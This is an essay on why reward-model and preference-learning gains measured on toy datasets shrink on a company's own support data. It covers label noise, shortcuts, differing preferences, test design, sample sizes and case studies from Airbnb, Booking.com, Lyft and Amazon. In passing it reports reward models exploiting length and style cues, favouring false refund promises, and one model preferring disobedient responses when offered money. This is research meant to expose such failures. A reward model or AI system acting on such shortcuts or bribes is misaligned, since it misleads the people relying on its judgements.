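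There is also some evidence of success at larger scale. When Wang, Lin and colleagues used their preference model in Alibaba's training pipeline, results on in-house evaluations rose by 4% to 8%. In the later study of alignment failures, which did not involve preference data, Anthropic found that its agents' methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those used in the search.

Model size is a poor explanation for the failed production attempt. Claude Sonnet 4 is far more capable than the small model on which the method had worked, so it should have produced stronger margins unless the production pairs were harder or the researchers asked the question badly.

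### One letter or reasons first

Other experiments are relevant to Wen and colleagues' suspicion that the single-letter forced choice was to blame. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three Qwen 3 models of different sizes on RewardBench, with and without reasoning first, and presented every pair in both orders. The table shows accuracy in percent, first without reasoning and then with it.

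| Model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 64.0 → 83.0 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 47.8 → 48.1 | 51.5 → 70.3 |
| 1.7 billion | 86.5 → 93.0 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 65.8 → 86.9 |
| 4 billion | 95.1 → 96.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 | 84.2 → 87.7 | 77.1 → 96.1 |

On hard chat pairs, reasoning added almost 19 points for the largest model but only two for the smallest, which stayed below chance. A team that tried reasoning only on the smallest model could wrongly conclude that it doesn't help with difficult pairs. For safety, a written rubric worked better than reasoning and brought the largest model to 95.3%. Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to safety judgements following a policy. Refund decisions also follow a policy, so a company might gain more from putting its rules in the prompt than from adding reasoning.

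Reasoning does not always help. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared three ways of asking a model to judge, each time using the probabilities of all possible answers instead of only the most likely one. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench in percent.

| Question to the model | Llama 8B, immediate answer | Llama 8B, reasons first | GPT-4o, immediate answer | GPT-4o, reasons first |
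|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which response is better? | 68.6 | 74.2 | 90.5 | 88.6 |
| Score both responses together | 76.8 | 72.1 | 87.6 | 87.1 |
| Score each response separately | 79.3 | 72.7 | 88.0 | 87.4 |

Choosing immediately between two responses was the worst option for the small Llama model, almost 11 points below scoring each response separately, but the best for GPT-4o. This only partly supports the suspicion about the production attempt, because the strong model there was highly capable, like GPT-4o. However, GPT-4o had been trained as an assistant, whereas the production attempt took its margins from a base model, which may be worse at answering direct questions.

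Having the models reason before they choose could also create a new problem for the method that failed. After giving reasons, the models assigned much more extreme probabilities to their choices, and GPT-4o's were almost always close to 0 or 1. If every margin is large, the method will overrule the weak teacher on nearly every disagreement, including those where the strong model is wrong.

It can also be hard to tell whether an advantage comes from reasoning or from training. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports that reward models that write out their reasoning reached 81.8% on subjective writing preferences, while ordinary ones reached 52.7%. However, general language models with strong reasoning did no better than models trained specifically for the task, so asking for reasons was not enough on its own.

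### When poor execution excuses every failure

Nearly every failed attempt leaves some prompt, model or setting untried. If the reasoning-first method also fails on the production pairs, the researchers can blame the wording of the prompt, then the learning rate, then the size of the model. Unless they limit how many times they retry with such changes, no result could count against the method.

Repeated attempts also bring back the selection effect. If ten useless configurations differ on 5% of 1,000 test pairs, the best will appear to gain about 0.8 points by luck. The half-point gain in Anthropic's production attempt came from the best configuration, so the true gain may have been smaller.

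To make the excuse testable, a team has to write down which model, prompt and data it will use, how many configurations it will try, and what gain on unused pairs will count as success, all before the retry. It should also state what the change is meant to fix. If the complaint is that asking the strong model for a single-letter answer hid what it knew, then letting it reason first should make its own judgements more accurate before any training. If those judgements stay close to chance, that attempt doesn't support the complaint. If they improve but the trained student doesn't, weak elicitation was not the only obstacle.

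Wen and colleagues' suspicion is specific enough for such a test, but they have not reported one. Until somebody runs it, poor execution remains a possible but undemonstrated cause of the production failure.

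## How to tell the explanations apart

All five explanations predict that a method's gain on a toy task will shrink or disappear on business data. But they predict different results when a team changes one thing and measures the gain again. Several causes can operate together, so a single test is rarely conclusive.

### Five tests and what each explanation predicts

The table shows what should happen if each explanation alone were true. "Gain" means the new method's advantage over its baseline. The fifth explanation has two rows because an inflated first result and poor execution predict opposite outcomes on fresh toy pairs.

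| Only cause | More judges relabel the business test pairs | Toy data no longer reveal length or model identity | Training adds a little business data | Accuracy and best-of-N on business prompts | Fresh toy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels | Gain grows | Toy gain stays | Measured accuracy rises little | Accuracy hardly rises, but careful judges find the chosen replies better | Gain stays |
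| Shortcuts | No change | Toy gain shrinks | Model improves | Neither improves | Gain stays |
| Different preferences | No change | Toy gain stays | Model improves if the prompt contains the context | Neither improves | Gain stays |
| Accuracy is not usefulness | Accuracy gain was already visible | Toy gain stays | Accuracy may rise without better replies | Accuracy improves, best-of-N does not | Gain stays |
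| Inflated first result | No change | No particular effect | Both methods improve equally | Neither improves | Gain disappears |
| Poor execution | No change | Toy gain stays | Baseline improves at least as much as the new method | Neither improves | Gain stays |

The fresh toy test should come first because it takes little work and needs no business data. If the gain disappears on that test, the team has much less to explain.

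If noisy labels are shrinking the measured gain, relabelling the pairs with more judges should raise it by a predictable amount. In the earlier example, a 4-point gain appears as 2.6 because judges agree only 71% of the time. Taking the majority vote of three judges would raise the measured gain to about 3.3, and five judges would raise it to about 3.7. If the disagreement instead comes from pairs with two equally good replies, extra votes won't help, and the team should compare the methods on the pairs where judges agree. The extra judges must be the same kind of people as the original judges and have the same information. If contractors relabel pairs that support agents had labelled, the test changes whose preferences are measured as well as the amount of noise.

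Shortcuts and different preferences are hard to separate because their rows are similar. It helps to have the toy task's annotators judge the business pairs too. If the toy-trained reward model matches their labels but not the agents', it has learned the annotators' preferences correctly, and the company's preferences are different. If it matches neither, it probably learned something that doesn't hold for the new prompts or responses.

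### Separating label errors from changed responses

Research on synthetic preference pairs offers a formal way to divide up the difference between two datasets. *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways for a language model to produce such pairs. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), one model writes two ordinary responses and another judges them, so the responses are realistic but some labels are wrong. In the RMBoost method, the model writes one response, the label is chosen in advance, and the model is then told to write a better or worse second response to match. The label is usually right, but the second response is one the model would not normally have written.

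For a prompt x, responses y₁ and y₂ and a label l, Shen and colleagues write the probability of an example as

$$P(x, y_1, y_2, l) = P(x)\,P(y_1 \mid x)\,P(y_2 \mid x)\,P(l \mid x, y_1, y_2)$$

Training on synthetic data is then equivalent to training on real data with each example multiplied by a weight β, its probability in the synthetic data divided by its probability in the real data. RLAIF distorts β through the labels and RMBoost distorts it through the second response. The prompts are the same in both, so they cancel out. A comparison of toy data (T) with business data (B) has to put them back:

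$$\beta = \underbrace{\frac{P_T(x)}{P_B(x)}}_{\text{prompts}} \cdot \underbrace{\frac{P_T(y_1, y_2 \mid x)}{P_B(y_1, y_2 \mid x)}}_{\text{responses}} \cdot \underbrace{\frac{P_T(l \mid x, y_1, y_2)}{P_B(l \mid x, y_1, y_2)}}_{\text{judgements}}$$

A team has to examine the three factors of β separately, because their product can be close to 1 even when all three differ greatly between the datasets. In the cancelled-flight example, with invented numbers, refund questions are a tenth as common in the toy data as in the company's, and pairs of one warm and one terse reply are twice as common. Annotators choose the warm reply 80% of the time and agents 20%. For a refund question where the warm reply wins, β is 0.1 × 2 × 4, or 0.8. Where the terse reply wins, β is 0.1 × 2 × 0.25, or 0.05, so the agents' usual choice has almost no effect on training.

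The judgement factor is the same whether the annotators made mistakes or had different preferences, so separating noise from preference shift requires repeated judgements and knowledge of who made them.

Shen and colleagues trained four reward models on synthetic versions of three public datasets. In all 12 combinations, the model trained on RMBoost's pairs was more accurate than the one trained on RLAIF's, by 1.2 to 11.7 points. Wrong labels apparently did more harm in these tests than unnatural responses, but which does more harm depends on how many labels are wrong and how unnatural the responses are.

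When the toy data contain no examples of a kind of comparison the business needs, β is zero and the reward model cannot learn from that kind of comparison. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) provides evidence that coverage matters, using reward models trained on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested on UltraFeedback. Models trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF separated their responses by reasonably large margins, yet did worse than one trained on SHP, whose comparisons overlapped more with UltraFeedback's.

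### Replacing one part of the toy data at a time

To test the three factors, a team can start with the toy data and replace the prompts, then the responses, then the judges and the context they see. At each stage, the team trains the baseline and the new method on that stage's pairs, tuning both with equal effort, and measures the gain on held-out pairs from the same stage. Testing a single toy-trained model at every stage would require less training, but it would only show whether that model transfers, not whether the method does.

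All the figures in this table are invented.

| Prompts | Who wrote the responses | Judges and context | Gain in pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Two public models | Contractors, no records | 4.0 points |
| Support questions | Two public models | Contractors, no records | 3.6 points |
| Support questions | Company's system | Contractors, no records | 1.2 points |
| Support questions | Company's system | Agents with the reservation | 0.4 points |
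| Support questions | Two public models | Agents with the reservation | 1.0 point |

Which change appears to matter most depends on the order in which the team makes them. In the first four rows, the new prompts lower the score by 0.4 points, the new responses by 2.4 and the new judges by 0.8, so the responses look like the main cause. The last row shows what happens when the judges change before the responses. In that order, the judges lower the score by 2.6 points and the responses by only 0.6.

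Such a reversal could occur if the new method mainly learned to recognise the better of the two public models by its style, and the contractors liked that style. The gain would then depend on having responses from two different models and judges who favour one of them. Removing either condition would eliminate most of the gain, leaving little for the other change to remove. Averaging over the two orders attributes 1.5 points to the responses and 1.7 to the judges, but these averages are less useful than the finding that the two interact.

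The prompts have to change before the context does, because an agent can't look up a reservation for a general chat prompt. Once the prompts are support questions, the team needs only four datasets to try changing the responses and judges in both orders.

The loss at the judges' step also combines noise with differences in preference. Suppose contractors agree on 90% of pairs and agents on 71%, with evenly spread errors. The extra noise alone would reduce a gain of 1.2 points to about 0.9, so noise would account for roughly 0.3 of the 0.8 points lost at that step. Having the contractors judge the pairs again with the reservation record in front of them could show how much of the rest comes from context and how much from who is judging. If the gain falls when they see the record, context matters more.

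Telling the explanations apart reliably takes a lot of data. In the earlier noise example, each gain has a standard error of 1.4 points with 1,000 test pairs per stage, so a drop of 2.4 points between two stages is only 1.2 standard errors. With 4,000 test pairs per stage, the same drop is 2.4 standard errors, but confirming the interaction in this example would take about 10,000 pairs in each of the four datasets. That many expert judgements would be expensive, so most teams could detect only large effects.

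For weak-to-strong methods, the team must also decide which data to train the weak teacher on. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained a weak image classifier on clean photographs and used its labels for corrupted photographs to train a stronger student. For 11 of 19 kinds of corruption, the student ended up worse than its teacher. If a teacher trained on toy pairs labels the business pairs, the gain may disappear because the teacher doesn't know the material, even though the method would work with a better teacher. The team should either retrain the teacher at every stage or test the effect of retraining in a separate step.

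### Experiments that changed prompts and responses separately

No public study appears to have run the whole sequence on business data, but a few have run parts of it on public data. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) took English texts with pairs of summaries, translated the texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and kept the original labels. They then tested an existing reward model on the translated data.

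| | English summaries | Translated summaries |
|---|---|---|
| English texts | 72.3% | 65.7% |
| Translated texts | 70.3% | 64.4% |

Translating the texts lowers accuracy by 2.0 points if done first and 1.3 if done second, while translating the summaries lowers it by 6.6 points if done first and 5.9 if done second. The summaries account for most of the drop in either order. The drop may not be entirely due to the reward model, because translation may also have blurred the differences that made one summary better. The model's confidence was a poor warning, since the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 14.5 to 20.0 points when only the summaries were translated.

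*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) bears more closely on whether a gain transfers. It compares ordinary, explicit reward models with the implicit ones that DPO produces. An implicit reward model scores a response by how much more probable DPO training has made it. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit model did better in 52.4% of the experiments, which is practically a tie. On other public datasets, it did better in 95.2%.

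Across the nine combinations of model and training data, the explicit models scored an average of 0.1 points lower than the implicit ones on the source dataset and 2.8 points higher elsewhere. With a seven-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on HH-RLHF, the implicit version was 3.6 points better on the source dataset but 2.0 points worse on the others. A toy test can therefore hide a useful improvement as well as exaggerate a useless one. Le and colleagues' experiments showed the same pattern with SEAM, which did poorly on HelpSteer3 but made gains elsewhere.

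Lin, Seto and colleagues then changed prompts and responses separately. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles that the same group of annotators had judged. To change the responses, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts, generated new answers with Llama models, and had GPT-4 label them under the original procedure. The explicit reward model did better than the implicit one in both tests. Further training guided by the explicit model also raised a small Gemma model's win rate against GPT-4 on an automated benchmark from 10.1% to 13.9%, while training guided by the implicit model raised it to 11.1%.

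There were exceptions. With the implicit version, small Gemma models trained on chatbot arena votes did about a point better on two of the other datasets and almost four points better on RewardBench. The explicit model strongly tends to do better, but a team would still have to check this on its own data.

### How far a little target data helps

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built the largest early collection of controlled shifts for *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. It has 69 pairs of source and target datasets, many of them made with ChatGPT, and they trained reward models on the sources. An undergraduate who checked samples from seven of the datasets agreed with about 94% of the labels, so label noise is unlikely to explain most of the failures.

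Some large shifts between training and test data barely reduced accuracy. A 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to judge Python programs was right on 84% of US history questions. Other shifts revealed strange preferences. After training on ordinary instructions, the same model preferred disobedient responses when the prompt offered the responder $100 to disobey.

On the GENIES benchmark, the method that did better on familiar data again did worse after a shift. Clymer and colleagues selected 15 shifts for the benchmark that standard training handled badly. On these shifts, standard training on source data improved on an untrained baseline by 4% of what the model was capable of, out of a possible 48%. A method that searches for a direction in the model's internal activity that separates good responses from bad ones gained 12%. When both methods trained on the target data instead, standard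 training was more accurate, at 94% against 86%.

No more than 650 target examples closed most of the gap, bringing accuracy close to 100% on most of the 69 shifts. This supports collecting a pilot set, but the result comes from clean labels and mostly synthetic text. A model would learn less from a similar number of labels by experts who often disagree.

GENIES also complicates the test that removes cues from the toy data. The trained reward models often made the same mistakes as the untrained baseline, which picks the response that the pretrained model finds more probable. Clymer and colleagues suspected that the source data had taught the reward models to favor probable responses. But how well that strategy worked on the source data correlated only weakly (0.2) with how much the mistakes overlapped on the target data. Some biases may come from pretraining, in which case balancing the toy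 data for length and authorship would not remove them.

Across the 69 shifts, smaller models' accuracy tracked that of the 30-billion-parameter model fairly well, with a correlation of 0.74 for a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.95 for a 13-billion-parameter model. But the difference in size between a small open model and a production model can be much larger than the differences tested here.

### A precedent from image recognition

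Image recognition researchers faced a similar problem earlier. They tested classifiers on artificially blurred or noisy photographs and hoped the results would hold for new, real ones. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 models under 213 conditions. Every ordinary model lost accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected copy of a standard test set, but accuracy on the old test almost perfectly predicted accuracy on the new one.

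Methods designed to improve robustness transferred much less well. Taori and colleagues measured effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on the new images minus the accuracy predicted from its results on the old ones. On ImageNetV2, effective robustness had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to artificial corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to deliberate attacks. Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and it did not always work.

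Later results were more encouraging. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) sorted 40 artificial corruptions into six categories and built tests with three from each. Results on these tests had average correlations of 0.71 to 0.80 with results on five natural test sets. The study used only 21 models and measured the plain drop in accuracy, so its figures do not directly contradict those of Taori and colleagues. For preference data, this suggests that several toy tasks that differ in distinct ways are a better guide than one, and that a method should have to do better than its higher general accuracy already predicts.

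### Which cruxes still need business data

Whether the toy gain was real needs no business data at all, since a fresh toy test can answer it.

The effect of noise is well understood in theory and in simulations, but a simple experiment is missing. A company could take a method whose gain has disappeared, collect more judgements on the same test pairs, and see whether the gain comes back.

Reward models trained on general chat data clearly learn shortcuts, but we don't know how much of a new method's gain depends on them, or whether that part of the gain is what disappears on business data. The evidence on whether different preferences explain the failures is also incomplete. Context clearly changes the right answer in synthetic pairs, but no public study seems to have tested this effect by having contractors and a company's own staff judge the same business pairs and then retraining the competing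 methods on each set of labels, which would probably settle more than any other missing experiment.

In public tasks and simulations, a reward model with higher accuracy does not always choose better replies in best-of-N sampling. A company could check whether this is also true on its own prompts by using blind judgements of the chosen replies.

Anthropic's production failure needs a different comparison because the pairs, the model and the training system all changed together. Two more runs of the same method would help, one with the small Qwen models on the production pairs and one with Claude Sonnet 4 on the public pairs. If only the run on the production pairs fails, the data are the likely cause. If only the run with Claude Sonnet 4 fails, the likelier cause is the model, its training system or the way the researchers questioned it. If both runs succeed, the method fails only when Claude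 Sonnet 4 is combined with the production pairs.

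## Checks to run before a large investment

A gain that holds up on a fresh toy test may still be worthless on a company's own data. Checking can take anywhere from an afternoon of computing to weeks of live traffic, so a team should start with the quickest check and stop once the results clearly show no benefit.

| Check | What it takes | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Test the method's premise | A few hundred unlabelled pairs and perhaps 100 labels | Whether this method deserves a pilot set |
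| Draw a pilot set | A few thousand real pairs, some of them judged twice | Whether the company could detect a useful gain |
| Compare with simple baselines | Several short training runs | Whether to pay for the method or for more labels |
| Run best-of-N and have experts judge blind | Several hundred expert comparisons | Whether higher accuracy brings better replies |
| Run a limited live trial | Real customers, usually for weeks | Whether to fund the full investment |

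No company appears to have published results from the whole sequence for a reward model. Airbnb's customer-support pilot comes closest. GitHub, Lyft, Booking.com and Amazon have described parts of the sequence for other kinds of systems.

### Testing the method's premise

The method that failed in Anthropic's production attempt relied on the strong model's margins, which a team can measure without any labels. The team could take 500 pairs of replies from its own system, ask the strong model about each pair in several wordings and both orders, and count how many of the weak teacher's labels the margins would overturn. Overturning 15 labels, or 3%, would make the labels 3 points more accurate if every change were right, but only 1.2 points more accurate if 70% were right, because the wrong changes would cancel some of the right ones. The method can also help by softening doubtful labels, but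 a count this low is a good reason to look for another method.

Having experts judge the 100 pairs with the largest margins would show whether weak margins contain any information. If the margins match the experts' choice in 80 pairs, rescaling them might work. If they match in only 52, the margins are probably useless, and the team can ask the model to give reasons before it chooses, then repeat the test before training anything.

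Other methods depend on other assumptions. A method that learns from ties works only if agents record ties, and one that adapts to each customer works only if customers come back. The confidence loss can help only where the student's predictions differ from its teacher's and the student is usually right.

Booking.com uses a similar check on models already in service. The true answer to a prediction may arrive months later or never, so the company looks at how a classifier's outputs are distributed (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019, *150 successful machine learning models*). A smooth curve with two peaks suggests that the model separates the two classes, and other shapes can reveal a defect early. For a reward model, the team would plot the score differences between paired replies, with the order within each pair chosen at random. A single narrow peak at zero means that the model scores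 most pairs nearly equally, but the replies may still differ in quality. Two clear peaks don't prove that the model is good, since a model that relies on length can produce them too.

### Drawing the pilot set

A pilot set should be a random sample of the cases the reward model will face. If a company collects only complaints, or cases that agents flagged as interesting, its results will reflect only those cases. Rare but expensive cases need extra sampling. If refund disputes make up 2% of traffic, a random sample of 2,000 pairs contains about 40. The team can add several hundred more and give refund disputes a lower weight when calculating overall accuracy.

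Generating test conversations with a language model is cheaper, but the simulated customers can be easier to serve than real ones. In their talk *Build Evals That Actually Matter*, Ung and Sharma (2026) described how they tested Lyft's support chatbot on simulated customers. A general-purpose model played the customers, who explained their problems patiently and completely, and the chatbot passed more than 90% of the tests. Real customers were impatient and left things out. The team then trained the simulator on real customers' messages, and the scores fell. They also sampled real support cases, varied them to cover unusual situations, and defined types of customer, such as the refund seeker and the person who wants a human agent immediately. Ung and Sharma give no figures for how well the harder test predicts live performance, so we can conclude only that the first test was too easy.

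DoorDash turns each real support transcript into one test scenario, which engineers can trace back to the original case. A language model plays the customer while a mock server supplies matching order data. According to InfoQ's *DoorDash Builds LLM Conversation Simulator to Test Customer Support Chatbots at Scale* (2026), changes that engineers validated this way cut the chatbot's hallucinations by roughly 90% before deployment. A company collecting preference data can use transcripts as realistic prompts, but it still needs its own staff to judge the replies.

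Labels that already exist in a company's logs need checking. GitHub used a language model to reduce false alarms in secret scanning, a service that warns developers about passwords and keys left in their code. *How to evaluate LLMs before production*, from GitHub, explains that a dismissed alert is not necessarily a false alarm, because the developer may have replaced the key, accepted the risk or cleared the alert to unblock other work. It recommends manual review for important or ambiguous groups of cases. A support desk would similarly be wrong to treat every unsent draft as a bad draft.

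Two agents should independently judge the same randomly chosen pairs from the pilot set. With 300 pairs, the team can estimate annotator agreement to within about five percentage points, then use that estimate to work out how much noise will shrink a measured gain and limit accuracy. Choosing only difficult pairs would make agreement look too low.

The team then needs three kinds of separation between training and test pairs:

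- By customer: all pairs from one customer go to the same side, so that the model can't score well by remembering that customer's taste or problem.
- By time: training pairs come from earlier weeks than test pairs, because the company will use the model on future cases.
- By response model: some test pairs contain replies from a model that wrote none of the training replies, which exposes a reward model that only recognises familiar writers.

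Requiring every test pair to be later, come from a new customer, and have responses from an unfamiliar model may leave too few pairs. The team can instead use later pairs from new customers as the main test set, and report results separately for pairs with responses from an unfamiliar model. It should also set aside a second test set to use only after a repair.

### What Airbnb collected in live support

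Zhao and colleagues ran Airbnb's pilot on a messaging channel where the 40 agents had hours to answer each US customer. Each agent annotated about 11 cases a day and stayed about as productive as colleagues who did no annotation. Agents recorded their preferences and adoption decisions, their reasons, whether the documents behind a suggestion were relevant, and what knowledge was missing. Choosing between the replies took a median of 1.3 minutes, but a few much longer cases raised the mean to 4.0.

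The team used these annotations to retrain the models that find documents, rank them and write replies. It compared the retrained models with the existing system and with models trained on older annotations, which reviewers had made offline.

| Measure | Existing system | Trained on offline annotations | Trained on live annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found in the top 75 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
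| Share of the top eight that is relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Citation overlap | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Response correctness | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

The offline annotations alone produced about 40% to 70% of each improvement. The comparison also favours the live annotations, because the test set came from the same live tool. Their clearest advantage was that an update took weeks instead of three months.

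A clear preference in side-by-side comparisons can come with a modest change in behaviour. People preferred the retrained system's replies 60% of the time and the old system's 33% of the time, but the rate at which agents adopted suggestions rose by only 4.5%. Zhao and colleagues do not report the underlying adoption rates or a randomised comparison.

The improvement depended heavily on the model. In a repeat of the experiment with other models, helpfulness rose by 0.26 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter one, but by only about 0.01 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen. A company that ran its pilot on a small model to save money and then deployed a large one would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

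The pilot's consistency score for preference labels is less certain than it looks. It was 0.832 in the main comparison, but in the later study of annotation timing it was about 72% with human reviewers and about 62% with a language model. Zhao and colleagues do not explain the difference. They justify averaging the human and model scores by citing a correlation above 0.90, but correlating only the eight averages they publish for the four steps also gives 0.90, so the reported correlation may be weak evidence of agreement on single cases.

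The pilot was short and covered only English, and the researchers warn that annotation could tire agents over time. Like most published live results, it also started from business data, so it doesn't test transfer from a toy task.

### How many pairs the test needs

To compare two reward models on the same pairs, count +1 when only the new model is right, −1 when only the old one is right, and 0 when both are right or both are wrong. The average of these numbers is the difference in accuracy, d. If π is the share of pairs on which exactly one model is right, the variance is π − d², and the standard error with n independent pairs is

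$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi - d^2}{n}}$$

For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level, the true gain has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). Since 2.8² is 7.84, the number of pairs is

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,(\pi - d^2)}{d^2}$$

| True gain | π = 0.10 | π = 0.20 | π = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 310 | 620 | 930 |
| 3 points | 860 | 1,730 | 2,610 |
| 1 point | 7,830 | 15,700 | 23,500 |
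| 0.5 points | 31,400 | 62,700 | 94,100 |

Halving the gain to be detected roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. Confirming a half-point gain like the one in Anthropic's production attempt would take about 62,700 pairs if π is 0.20, so most teams should decide beforehand that a gain this small isn't worth pursuing.

Most of these pairs need no label. Each pair has only two replies, so exactly one model is right whenever the two models choose differently. The team can measure π, the share of pairs on which the models differ, before collecting any labels, and then have experts judge only those pairs. Detecting a 3-point gain then takes about 350 labels instead of 1,730, and a half-point gain about 12,500 instead of 62,700. At Airbnb's average of four minutes per comparison, 350 labels take about 23 hours. At the $86 that OpenAI estimated for one expert review in GDPval, they cost about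 $30,000. To estimate either model's accuracy, rather than just the difference between them, the team also needs labels for a random sample of pairs.

The value of d must be the gain expected when measured with imperfect labels. In the earlier example, 71% agreement between judges shrinks a 4-point gain to 2.6 points, which raises the number of pairs needed from about 970 to 2,310 when π is 0.20.

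Repeated pairs from one customer raise it further. If a customer always wants short replies, the fifth pair from that customer adds little to the first four. With m pairs per customer, the team has to multiply n by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where ρ measures how similar the +1, 0 and −1 results are within one customer. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. With five pairs per customer and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 1.4 and the 1,730 pairs become about 2,430. With 20 pairs per customer, they become about 5,000. Taking one pair from each customer avoids the problem.

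Cases from the same agent can also be correlated, which makes them less informative than independent cases. Airbnb's 40 agents handled about 125 annotated cases each. If the correlation within an agent's cases (ρ) were only 0.02, the 5,000 cases would be as informative as about 1,400 independent ones. For a pilot set, recruiting more agents may therefore be better than asking the same few for more labels.

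### Comparing the method with simple baselines

The most important comparison is between the new method and the plain method it is meant to replace, with equal effort spent on tuning both. Three other baselines help explain the result. A length-only model always picks the longer reply or always picks the shorter one, depending on which won more often in the training data. A response-only model is a normal reward model that never receives the prompt. The third is the plain method with a few hundred labelled pairs from the company added to its training data.

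The accuracies in this table are invented.

| Reward model | Public test pairs | Pilot set |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 58% | 52% |
| Response only | 66% | 61% |
| Plain method, public training pairs | 72% | 64% |
| New method, public training pairs | 76% | 65% |
| Plain method, plus 500 company pairs | – | 70% |

The new method's gain has shrunk from four points to one here, and the pilot set is probably too small to distinguish one point from zero. Adding 500 company pairs to the plain method's training data raised accuracy by six points, so the company should spend its money on labels. It should then train the new method on the same 500 pairs, because the method might still help with suitable data.

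The response-only model reaches 61% on the pilot set without reading the customer's question, and the full model scores only three points higher. That could mean the full model relies on shortcuts, but some good reasons to prefer one reply are visible without the question, such as rudeness or a promise the company never makes. To tell the two apart, the team could attach each pair of replies to a different customer's question. If the full model's choices barely change, it isn't using the question.

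A prompted language model is another useful baseline, because it may make a new reward model unnecessary. At Airbnb, Zhao and colleagues trained an evaluator on human preference pairs, and it agreed with their experts about 80% of the time. GPT-4 also reached about 80% when they combined its answers to seven yes-or-no prompts about helpfulness.

These comparisons are only useful if the team knows what changed between runs. GitHub recorded the prompt, model, dataset version and system settings for every run and changed one major component at a time. It first tested a new prompt and a new model separately so that it could tell which one caused an improvement. The engineers also sorted errors by likely source: model, prompt, input, surrounding pipeline, dataset or label. If the pilot set contains 60 errors on refund questions and 40 of them involve missing reservation records, the team should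 fix the records before trying another loss function.

### Best-of-N with blind experts

Accuracy on pairs can mislead, so the next check tests the reward model the way the product would use it. The company's policy model writes 16 drafts for each of several hundred new customer messages, and the old and new reward models each choose one. When the choices differ, experts compare the two drafts in random order, with the customer's records but without knowing which model chose which. In a smaller sample, experts should also compare the new model's choice with a random draft, because comparing the two models doesn't show whether either is better than choosing at random.

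The sample-size formula also applies here, with π as the share of comparisons in which experts name a winner and d as the new model's share of wins minus its share of losses. If experts always name a winner and the new model wins 55% of the time, d is 0.10 and the team needs about 780 comparisons. At 60%, the team needs about 190. If the new model won 60% of comparisons and lost 33%, as Airbnb's retrained system did, the team would need only about 95.

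Ung and Sharma warn against reading much into scores of 84% and 88% on 50 conversations, because the difference is just two conversations. Small tests are tempting because expert time is expensive, but a team would need about 970 conversations to detect a 4-point gain reliably if the two systems differed on a fifth of them.

Experts should also read a few of the drafts that the reward model scores highest in much larger sets, because this takes little work and can reveal a lot. In the earlier example of a reward model that favours false refund promises, an expert who reads the top-scoring draft of 64 for each of 20 refund questions would expect to find about 15 such promises.

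This test doesn't show what reinforcement learning would do. If the company plans to use reinforcement learning, it should next do a short training run with its own policy model and have experts judge the new replies in the same way.

### Live trials and what offline gains predict

A study at Booking.com gives a strong reason to run the live trial. Bernardi and colleagues tested new versions of successful models against the versions they were meant to replace. They compared each new version's offline improvement with the change in a business measure, such as bookings, in a randomised trial. Data Science Central's *Surprise*, a summary of the study, reports a correlation of −0.1 for 23 classifiers and rankers. If each contributed one comparison, a true correlation of up to about 0.3 would also fit the data, so the study doesn't prove that offline gains are irrelevant, but it suggests that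 their size was a poor guide to their commercial value.

Bernardi and colleagues suggest several reasons why a better model may not add business value. A product that already works well may have no more value to gain. The old and new models may agree so often that few customers notice a difference. A model can also become too good at predicting a substitute for the real goal. One model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one on the customer's screen. This increased clicks, presumably because customers compared all the similar hotels, but it reduced bookings.

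Customers may dislike a prediction even when it is accurate. According to PhocusWire, Booking.com tested a feature that predicted which room a traveller would choose and displayed it. The prediction was right 75% of the time, but users hated the feature so much that the result was clear within a day.

Newer evidence from Amazon is more favourable to offline tests. In *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) compared 114 pairs of search rankers in live experiments using interleaving, which merges two rankings into one list to see which ranking's products customers buy. The best offline measures matched the live winner in 97% of the 101 pairs with a significant live difference.

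This high figure came from using actual purchases as the label. When the offline measures used estimated purchase probabilities, they identified the winner in only 66% to 78% of the significant pairs. The probability-based measures were still at least as good as the purchase-based ones at finding statistically significant differences between rankers, so a significant difference can favor the wrong model.

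Booking.com compared the size of offline and business gains among new versions of models that had already succeeded, whereas Amazon asked only which ranker would win. Amazon's best offline measures measured the same behaviour as its live test, and they covered about two million queries that the researchers replayed shortly after customers had typed them. Neither study involved reward models for language, but they suggest that a pilot set will be most useful when its cases are recent and its labels are close to the outcome the company cares about.

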